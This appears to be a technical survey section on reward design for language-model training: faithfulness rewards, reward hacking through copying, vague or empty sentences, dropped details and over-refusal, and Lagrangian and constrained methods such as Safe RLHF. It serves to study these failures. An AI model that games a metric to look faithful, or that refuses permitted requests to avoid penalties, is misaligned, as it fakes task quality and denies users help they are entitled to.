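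Most faithfulness rewards measure the share of a text's claims or sentences that the source supports. A summary that makes ten claims, eight of which the article supports, scores 0.8. A summary that makes only one claim, which the article supports, scores 1.0, although it gives the reader seven fewer supported claims.

The same incentive applies to each claim. Suppose a summary has $n$ claims with an average chance $s$ of being supported. Adding a claim with chance $p$ changes the expected score to

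$$\frac{ns + p}{n+1}$$

which is higher than $s$ only if $p$ is greater than $s$. The policy therefore gains by dropping any claim that is less certain than the average. That raises the average, so another claim may then be worth dropping, until only the safest are left.

A policy can also get a perfect score without writing less. It can copy sentences from the source, which nearly always supports them, or it can be vague. For example, "The company published its results" is less likely to be wrong than a sentence that gives the profit.

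### Alternating faithfulness and coverage

An obvious remedy is to reward coverage as well. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*, tried this on summaries of the answers people had posted to questions on Yahoo! Answers. They used three rewards:

- The *entailment reward* uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. For each summary sentence, it takes the highest probability given by any single source sentence, then averages these over the summary.
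- The *semantic area* reward turns each summary sentence into a point on a plane and measures the area the points span. Sentences that all make the same point span a small area.
- ROUGE-L is a version of the word-overlap score ROUGE.

The choice of classifier mattered. Two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on a standard entailment test, but one ranked a faithful sentence above an unfaithful one 89.8% of the time and the other only 71.9%. The better classifier's rate fell to 78.6% when it had to compare each sentence with a whole article.

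Fabbri and colleagues alternated between three rewards, using one per batch, instead of adding them together. They also kept a likelihood term, as in the mixed likelihood loss described earlier. Over many small updates, alternating pushes the policy in roughly the same direction as the average of the three rewards. The developer doesn't have to choose weights, but the weights are in effect equal, and a reward that varies more still has more influence.

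| Training reward | Entailment score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 48.13 | 29.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.29 | 29.46 |
| Entailment | 56.68 | 29.23 |
| Semantic area | 51.14 | 29.60 |
| All three, alternating | 51.18 | 29.65 |

The alternating version kept only about a third of the gain in entailment, which is unsurprising because the entailment reward guides one batch in three. Two annotators rated summaries of 50 question threads from 1 to 5. With all three rewards, faithfulness rose significantly, from 3.72 to 4.13, but the rise in coverage from 4.45 to 4.57 was not statistically significant. The entailment reward therefore probably caused most of the improvement in the ratings, although the annotators did not rate the models trained on single rewards.

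For a later version of the project, *AnswerSumm* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), professional linguists wrote training summaries, and the researchers added automatically built ones. When they trained on both kinds, alternating the entailment and semantic area rewards barely changed the scores for entailment (0.77 to 0.76) and semantic area (0.01 to 0.05). Only 3.9% of the words in the trained model's summaries were new, compared with 21% in the linguists' summaries. The linguists' summaries had an entailment score of 0.46, so the entailment reward was higher for near-copies than for good human writing.

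### Separating faithfulness from copying

A rise in faithfulness may therefore mean only that a model copies more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying alone can increase faithfulness. They sorted training examples for a headline-writing task into four groups by how many of the headline's words also occurred in the source, then trained a model on each group without any method for improving faithfulness. People then rated the models' headlines for 200 articles.

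| Model | Words also in the source | Rated faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples the model predicts worst, and DAE ignores words that a factuality classifier marks as not factual. Both beat the model trained on all examples by at least three points. But a straight line between the third and fourth quarters gives about 87.8% at Loss Truncation's level of copying and 87.5% at DAE's. Both methods scored slightly lower than that, so their apparent gains could come entirely from copying.

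The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. Ladhak and colleagues' *selector* takes one headline from each of the four models and picks the least copied one that a classifier labels faithful. It copied much less than the model trained on all examples and was about as faithful. None of these methods used reinforcement learning, but the comparison suggests that any reported gain from a faithfulness reward should be accompanied by a measure of how much the model copies.

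### An entailment reward with a KL anchor

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, relied on a KL penalty instead of a coverage reward. They trained models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. The human summaries in the dataset are the articles' opening sentences, which often contain details missing from the rest of the article. According to earlier work, the rest of the article supports only about 20% of these summaries, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported details.

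The entailment classifier needs a finished summary, so its reward arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. For a whole summary $y$ of an article $x$, the total is

$$R(y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference model, or *anchor*, is the original summariser. Because the reward is a logarithm, the formula for the best policy takes a simple form if training does not discount later rewards:

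$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 with the weaker anchor ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 4 with the stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$). If one summary has an entailment probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, the odds in favour of the first grow by a factor of about 198 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10 at $\alpha = 0.2$. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the factors are only 2.4 and 1.5. The policy therefore gains little by cutting more detail from a summary that already has a high entailment probability.

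The largest models had 11 billion parameters. Three people answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries from every model.

| Model | Accepted by the classifier | Average length (tokens) | Words also in the article | Supported (human) | Salient (human) | Concise (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 21.7 | 68.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Stronger anchor ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 83.2% | 20.1 | 72.1% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
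| Weaker anchor ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 94.7% | 17.7 | 75.0% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

With the weaker anchor, summaries were 18% shorter and used more of the article's vocabulary, but the average run of copied words was still only about one word long. Raters preferred these summaries on all three questions, and nearly all were still easy to understand. The two versions also differed in how randomly they sampled text, but a separate experiment that varied both settings confirmed that a weaker anchor led to more entailment and shorter summaries.

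The classifier was far more lenient than the human raters. But it was about as lenient before training, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit its mistakes much further. Many of the remaining errors were invented names, places or job titles. One summary correctly called a man the Irish ambassador, but the article never mentioned his job.

The policy did take shortcuts by leaving out details or making them vaguer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime behind an arrest. In 13, it had made a detail more general, for example by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Such changes can improve one-sentence summaries that start out full of invented details, but in a long report they could remove information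 the reader needs.

The anchor did not always prevent a collapse. When Roit and colleagues compared model sizes using the same settings, the 220-million-parameter model learned to write summaries half as long as the human ones, while the larger models' summaries barely changed in length. They suggest that a small anchor model may be worse at penalizing uninformative summaries.

### Precision, detail and relevance

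Long answers make it easier to gain by leaving things out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to reason before writing long factual answers. Their reward measures *factuality*, which means that the evidence comes from a web search instead of a given source. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks each claim against the search results. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, the reward is

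$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\,\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

An answer in the wrong format earns −1. The first term is precision, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to penalise irrelevant facts by having the original model write its own answer and then judge whether the new one is better. In an early experiment, when asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, a policy wrote that he practised immigration law, then listed many correct facts about immigration law in general.

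Chen and colleagues tested the terms in different combinations. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
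| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. The main model omits the detail reward. With that reward included at $\lambda = 0.1$, answers contained 88% more supported claims than the original model's, but GPT-4o chose them less often, probably because many of the extra facts were irrelevant.

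The paper introduces the detail reward because training for precision alone tends to shorten answers, yet in this test it increased the number of supported claims. This may be due to the $+1$ in the denominator, which prevents division by zero but also favours longer answers. With it, one correct claim scores $1/2$, while ten claims with eight supported score $8/11$, or 0.73. The longer answer therefore scores higher, the reverse of the example at the start of the section.

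The smaller detail reward is also surprisingly effective for its size. At $\lambda = 0.01$, increasing the supported claims from 30 to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the difference between the second and third rows may be due to chance.

The final evaluation used the original version of the claim checker, which followed the same method as the one used in training but with different models. Chen and colleagues did not collect human ratings because they considered them too expensive. On one of the six question sets, the main model's win rate was only 47.1%.

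*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also supplements a factuality reward with a preference reward model that scores readability and overall quality. Two smaller terms reward the right format and penalise excessive length.

### Copying in answers based on search results

Copying is a greater risk when the source passages are in the prompt. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that write long answers from retrieved passages. Their basic reward is the share of sentences that a checker finds supported. If the passages support a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of the sentences the model writes itself, and a share $\rho$ of all sentences are copied, the reward is

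$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one collection with human labels, 1.9% of the sentences that models copied from the source were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the sentences they wrote themselves. At those rates, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% would raise the reward from 0.92 to 0.95, even though the sentences the models wrote themselves would be no more reliable.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, with and without common safeguards. In the table, a sentence is *empty* if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. *Exact match* checks for known correct answers.

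| Training | Reward | Exact match | Length in words | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |

Without safeguards, the policy wrote short answers and copied most of them. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty made the policy refuse most questions. DPO also increased copying, even when both answers in each training pair contained about the same amount of copied text.

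Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the sentences that the models wrote themselves and that the passages supported, counting only sentences whose probability it changed. Because these rates are so close, GRPO can hardly teach the policy to prefer one kind of sentence to the other.

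Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence scores zero if it is mostly copied, if the question alone supports it, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise, its score rises towards 1 with the checker's confidence. The training program then compares each sentence's score with those of all the sentences in the answers sampled for that question. In the paper's example, an answer with one copied, one empty and one well-supported sentence received the full basic reward, and GRPO reinforced all three sentences. ASC reinforced only the well-supported one and made the other two less likely.

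The researchers tested four models on five collections of questions. In the median case, ASC reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. The evaluation used checkers that had not been used in training, and human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. Models trained with a simpler version, which rewarded each sentence for support but did not test for copying or emptiness, still took some shortcut in nearly every case. This suggests that those tests do much to prevent shortcuts, although the simpler version also differed in giving full credit to any sentence just above the checker's threshold.

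Two LLM judges rated ASC's complete answers about as good as the untrained model's, despite ASC's greater reliability, and rated no other method's answers as highly. ASC dates from October 2026, and other groups have yet to reproduce it. A policy might evade the copying test by changing a few words in each sentence, because the test counts only exact matches.

Whether copying from the source is a fault depends on the use. A reader checking a legal clause may prefer the exact words. Pham and colleagues cite a 2026 method that trains models to copy more so that they invent less, but they also cite a 2023 study of AI search engines in which answers that copied more seemed less useful to readers.

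The same weakness affects written reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewards every reasoning sentence that is faithful to the context. Models learned to write correct steps that added nothing, so the paper introduces a penalty for steps that provide no new information. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a medical model to search for evidence, gives the accuracy reward for a correct answer only if the explanation is faithful enough. It also penalizes the model for retrieving nothing.

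### The same problem in image captions

When a model describes a picture, the picture is the source. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained captioning models at Apple with three rewards. *Precision* is the share of a caption's claims that are correct and refer to something a person could point to in the picture. *Recall* is the share of a reference caption's claims that the new caption covers. *Language quality* is an LLM judge's average rating for clarity, fluency and coherence, set to 0 unless the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference.

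The researchers removed one part at a time while training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA tests whether a caption contains enough information to answer questions about the picture, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

| Reward | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
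| All parts | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the pointing test | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Without the length condition | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |

The language-quality reward does most to keep the captions readable. Without it, captions became nearly twice as long and did much worse in paired comparisons, even though the two measures of content improved slightly. The pattern is similar for CapRL, an earlier model whose reward depended only on whether another model could answer questions from the caption. Its captions averaged 403 in length and scored 82.6 on CaptionQA but −50.6 on CapArena.

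The length condition kept captions from becoming too short. Without it, their length fell to 81, probably because shorter captions contain fewer mistakes, and the recall reward was not enough to stop this. An upper limit alone did not help, since captions still averaged 80 when they could be up to three times as long as the reference.

The pointing test discourages vague captions. Without it, the model filled a caption of three stone blocks with remarks about "calm and tranquility" and the beauty of nature. A judge has little basis for rejecting such remarks, just as Pham and colleagues' checker could not reject empty sentences.

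The recall reward contributed least. Removing it barely changed the two content scores, and the drop on CapArena may be noise, because the full version scored −12.0 in this comparison but −19.0 in another in the same paper. The results also depend on how the rewards are combined. The full version standardises each reward separately before adding them. When the researchers added the rewards before standardising, all three scores fell below the untrained model's.

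How much a recall reward helps also depends on its reference captions. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write new captions for their main experiments. When the reward used the captions that came with the pictures instead, DCScore was 46.8, five points lower than with no recall reward.

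## Rules for combining several rewards into one

Most training methods need a single number for each response, so a developer with several rewards must choose a rule for combining them. Common choices are a weighted sum, a product, a gate and a constraint. These rules can rank the same responses differently, even when the individual scores are unchanged.

### Sums, products and gates

In an invented example, a policy can respond to a risky prompt in three ways. A refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for help, a partial answer scores 0.9 and 0.3, and an unsafe answer scores 0 and 1.

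A weighted sum with a weight of 1 on safety and $w$ on help gives the refusal $1 + 0.1w$, the partial answer $0.9 + 0.3w$ and the unsafe answer $w$. The partial answer beats the refusal if $w$ is above 0.5, and it beats the unsafe answer if $w$ is below about 1.29. A product rule multiplies the two scores. A gate rule counts the help score only if the safety score reaches a threshold.

| Rule | Refusal | Partial answer | Unsafe answer | Highest |
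|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $w = 0.3$ | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Refusal |
| Sum, $w = 1$ | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Partial answer |
| Sum, $w = 2$ | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Unsafe answer |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0 | Partial answer |
| Gate at 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | Partial answer |
| Gate at 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Refusal |

The range of good weights differs between prompts. If the partial answer's help score were 0.2 instead of 0.3, $w$ would have to be between 1 and about 1.13. Training uses the same weight for every prompt, so a weight that works on average can still favour refusals on some prompts and unsafe answers on others.

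Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does for safe-completions, ranks the partial answer first without a weight. However, it still determines how much extra help can make up for lower safety. A riskier answer with a safety score of 0.5 and a help score of 0.6 would earn 0.30, more than the partial answer. Squaring the safety score before multiplying would reverse that order, giving 0.15 for the riskier answer and 0.24 for the partial one, so the exponent acts as an implicit weight.

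A product also requires scores with a meaningful zero. Adding 2 to every help score leaves the weighted sum's choice unchanged, but the product then ranks the refusal (2.10) above the partial answer (2.07). Reward models that learn from human comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so multiplying their raw scores makes little sense. Multiplying every help score by ten leaves the product's choice unchanged, but it affects the weighted sum as if $w$ were ten times larger.

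A gate is easy to understand, but its effect depends heavily on where the threshold is. Above the threshold, a safety score of 0.86 gets the same reward as a score of 1, so the policy can move towards the threshold, where a small error by the safety scorer lets a bad answer through. A nearly safe answer below the threshold gets no more reward than a dangerous one, so gradual improvement goes unrewarded. The reward-model bonus and CALIF's likelihood range, both used in training on output constraints, are gates that add or remove part of the reward.

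### The Pareto frontier

One response *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of responses that no other response dominates. All three responses in the example are on it. A response with a safety score of 0.8 and a help score of 0.2 would not be on it, because the partial answer is both safer and more helpful. The frontier excludes dominated responses but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones is best.

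On a graph of safety against helpfulness, responses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Choosing the highest sum means moving this line outwards until it touches only the last point. If the frontier curves inwards, that last point is always on one side of the dent, so responses in the dent are never chosen.

If the partial answer's help score falls to 0.15, it is still on the frontier, since the refusal is less helpful and the unsafe answer is less safe. But the weighted sum now ranks it above the refusal only if $w$ is above 2, and above the unsafe answer only if $w$ is below about 1.06, so no weight selects it. The product of the scores still selects it, with 0.135 against 0.10 for the refusal, and so does a gate at 0.85.

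This matters if the developer cares about each response and not only about averages. A policy that refuses 90% of the time and gives the unsafe answer 10% of the time has an average safety of 0.9 and an average help of 0.19, which is better than always giving the partial answer. Mixing responses in this way fills in every dent, so a weighted sum misses nothing if only averages count. But each user receives one response, so one user in ten would get the unsafe answer.

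Researchers usually estimate the frontier by training several policies with different weights and plotting their average scores. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) did this for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, a collection of human comparisons of answers to sensitive prompts. When harmlessness had a high weight, the paper's method scored slightly lower on harmlessness than its competitors but much higher on helpfulness. Neither was better on both objectives, so the scores alone don't show which policy to prefer.

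### What a constraint on the average permits

A constrained method maximises one score while keeping another above a set minimum. If every response in the original example must have a safety score of at least 0.85, the best choice is the partial answer, with a help score of 0.3. Guaranteeing the minimum for every response a language model might write is hard, so most methods constrain the average score instead.

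The average constraint has a different solution. The partial answer's safety score is 0.05 above the minimum, so the policy can give some unsafe answers. If $q$ is the share of completely unsafe answers, average safety is $0.9(1-q)$, which equals the 0.85 minimum when $q$ is about 5.6%, or one answer in 18. Average help rises from 0.30 to 0.34.

Training can enforce such a constraint with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight $\lambda$ that the training program adjusts as it goes. The policy maximises

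$$\mathbb{E}[h] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[s] - 0.85\big)$$

where $h$ is help and $s$ is safety. After each round, the program raises $\lambda$ if average safety is below 0.85 and lowers it, though never below 0, if average safety is above that. For a fixed $\lambda$, this is a weighted sum with $w = 1/\lambda$. The developer therefore chooses a safety level and lets training find the weight.

In the example, the partial answer and the unsafe answer tie at $\lambda \approx 0.78$, which corresponds to the upper limit of 1.29 for $w$. Suppose the policy always gives whichever answer currently has the higher total, and $\lambda$ changes in proportion to the gap from 0.85. A round of unsafe answers raises $\lambda$ 17 times as much as a round of partial answers lowers it, so the policy gives the unsafe answer in about one round in 18. This is the right mixture when averaged over training, but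 the final policy could be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, depending on when training stops. Real policies change more gradually, especially with a KL penalty, but their multipliers can also oscillate.

### Separate reward and cost models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University applied this approach to a language model. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and separately for harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

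The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the harmlessness data trained a *cost model*, which gives harmful answers higher scores. A cost limit is useful only if the scores have a fixed zero, which comparisons alone do not provide. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the cost model's training for each labelled answer:

$$-\log\sigma\big(z\,C(x,y)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, and $z$ is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. This pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

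The original aim was a cost of at most zero for every answer, but training constrained the average. The multiplier followed the rule

$$\log\lambda_{k+1} = \log\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which recent average cost exceeds the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and an average cost 2 points over the limit, $\lambda$ grows by about 2%. The program also divided the combined training objective by $1 + \lambda$, so a large multiplier changed the balance between the two scores without making the updates larger.

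Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. They wrote new adversarial prompts before the second and third rounds and lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3. The share of answers that human labelers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo ratings from human comparisons rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. None of these figures measures refusals of harmless requests, so a model could score well and still be too cautious in everyday use.

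The researchers also trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluation. This is a little surprising, since the multiplier acts as a fixed weight once it settles. Changing the balance during training may have helped, or the multiplier may have settled at a value that was not among the seven.

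### Limiting violations in individual answers

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the weakness of constraints on average cost "safety compensation", because very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. Costs without a lower limit make this worse. If harmful answers cost 5 and refusals cost −10, two thirds of a policy's answers could be harmful before its average cost exceeded zero.

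In the paper's experiments, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training when the constraint applied to the average cost. Dai and colleagues ended with a much lower rate of unsafe answers, but they trained for three rounds and used a stricter limit in the last two. The paper's remedy is to replace each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ and require the average to be zero. A very safe answer then counts as 0 instead of a negative number, so it cannot offset a harmful one. With this change, only a few answers per batch remained unsafe.

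A penalty of this kind also makes a fixed weight easier to choose. In the invented example, let the total reward be

$$h - \nu\,\max(0,\; 0.85 - s)$$

The refusal earns 0.1, the partial answer 0.3 and the unsafe answer $1 - 0.85\nu$, where $\nu$ is the penalty weight. The partial answer scores highest for any $\nu$ above about 0.82, whereas with the ordinary weighted sum it scores highest only for weights within a limited range. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier.

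A very large penalty can still cause over-refusal if the policy makes mistakes. Suppose it attempts the partial answer but gives the unsafe one 10% of the time. Its average reward is then $0.37 - 0.085\nu$. Once $\nu$ exceeds about 3.2, this falls below the 0.1 reward for refusing, so the policy would earn more by always refusing.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, kept the average constraint but added a safety margin. During training, their method limits the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so it also discourages costs that vary widely. Afterwards, it tests the policy on prompts held back from training. It accepts the policy only if

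$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

where $\bar{C}$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost on $m$ prompts, $\tau$ is the limit, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. If the policy fails, the method reports that it found no solution.

In a test on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, GPT-4 compared the new method's answers to 100 prompts with those of a model trained by Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time, and more harmless 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time. The researchers also trained once with each method at each of five cost limits. The new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest.

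They tested the guarantee in 30 trials with a smaller model, and none failed. This result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%, so it only narrowly supports the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only average cost, and it depends on the cost model and on users' prompts resembling the test prompts. In the invented example, a policy with about 5.1% unsafe answers could pass a test on 4,000 prompts at 90% confidence. Chittepu and colleagues left out the term that Safe RLHF used to fix the cost model's zero, so a limit of 0 in their experiments doesn't clearly separate harmful from harmless answers. Both methods in the comparison used the same cost model, however.

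### Other successors to Safe RLHF

Some later work changes the scores instead of the rule. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text, instructs annotators to give a refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step. In the invented example, the refusal would then score 0 for safety and 0.1 for help. That is worse than the partial answer on both scores, and a weighted sum would pick the partial answer for any $w$ below 1.29. However, a score that treats an unhelpful refusal as harmful no longer measures safety alone, so a developer can't use it to find out how often the model causes harm.

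Another motive for change is to reduce memory use and computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF needs a lot of both because it has to train a reward model, a cost model and the policy itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model writes. The same paper describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that solves the constrained problem by supervised learning.

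Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, argues that multiplier methods often enforce constraints weakly or oscillate. His alternative for language models, MOPO, also maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, but it updates the policy with an explicit formula. Changing the thresholds produces different trade-offs along the Pareto frontier, much as changing the weights does for a weighted sum.

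### Holding each reward near its useful limit

A constraint can also prevent a policy from pursuing a reward too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two rewards. METEOR measures how well the words match a human reply, counting synonyms as matches. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts the line in the same category as the human reply, such as a question or a statement of information, and 0 otherwise.

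The researchers represented true quality with the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the human reply and three of variety and length. They chose this average because it eventually falls when training pushes either reward too far, and they did not claim that it matches human preferences.

They first trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the reward value at which the evaluation score peaks the *proxy point*, because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful substitute for quality.

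The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. To find the best combination, the researchers plotted the evaluation score against both rewards and fitted a surface to the results. The surface peaked at a different place from the proxy points found for each reward separately. A developer who tunes each reward on its own may therefore set the wrong limits for using them together.

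Moskovitz and colleagues then compared five ways of training:

| Method | What the policy tries to do |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the weighted squared distance from the two proxy points |
| All-PPO | Maximise a weighted sum while keeping each reward at or below its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model while keeping each reward at or above its proxy point |
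| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model while keeping each reward exactly at its proxy point |

The last two methods reverse the usual roles by making a small KL divergence the main goal and treating the rewards as constraints. In ξ-PPO the multipliers can be negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it rises above its proxy point.

In the main experiments, the thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Over five runs of each method, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO, the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training; in one run, its multipliers and rewards swung widely.

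Thresholds set at the proxy points worked better than thresholds 10% higher or lower. With lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster but levelled off sooner. With higher ones, training put little weight on staying close to the original model, and the policy over-optimised the rewards. Thresholds that accounted for the correlation also did better than the separate proxy points. When the researchers trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO remained more stable than PPO, whose fixed weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

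PPO and PPO-SAT used the best weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number the researchers needed to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the researchers used the same evaluation score to set the thresholds and judge the results, and no people rated the text. The experiments show that constraints can keep rewards near chosen values and that this helps if the values are right. They give less evidence that the resulting conversations were better to read.

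Finding the right thresholds requires a measure of true quality, which developers often lack. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a search procedure that adjusts the thresholds within a single longer run, and it achieved a strong evaluation score with much less total training. They warn that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the first guesses may already have been close to good ones. The method has only been tested with two rewards in this setting, and each extra reward would make the search harder.

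### Giving less weight to uninformative rules

Safety rewards often combine many scores, such as those for privacy, discrimination and toxic language. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to weight these scores without further training. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, then checked how often each rule's ratings favoured the answer that people preferred.

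Rules with more widely spread ratings were less accurate. The researchers measured the spread by entropy, which is highest when every rating is equally common. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.84 on one set of human preferences and −0.96 on another. They therefore gave rule $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of its ratings and $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula penalises entropy. At their setting of $\tau = 2$, a rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 1.5.

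They tested the combined reward on the safety tasks in RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

| Weights for the ten rules | All safety tasks | Questions a model should not answer | Harmless questions that sound risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% | 81.6% | 65.3% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Set by a trained network | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
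| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |

Most of ENCORE's advantage came from a set of questions that a model should refuse. On harmless questions that sound risky, where a poor reward model encourages over-refusal, ENCORE beat equal weights by only two points. With a different base model, ENCORE scored 83.1% overall, compared with 77.7% for equal weights, and the gain on these harmless questions was much larger, from 42.0% to 68.8%.

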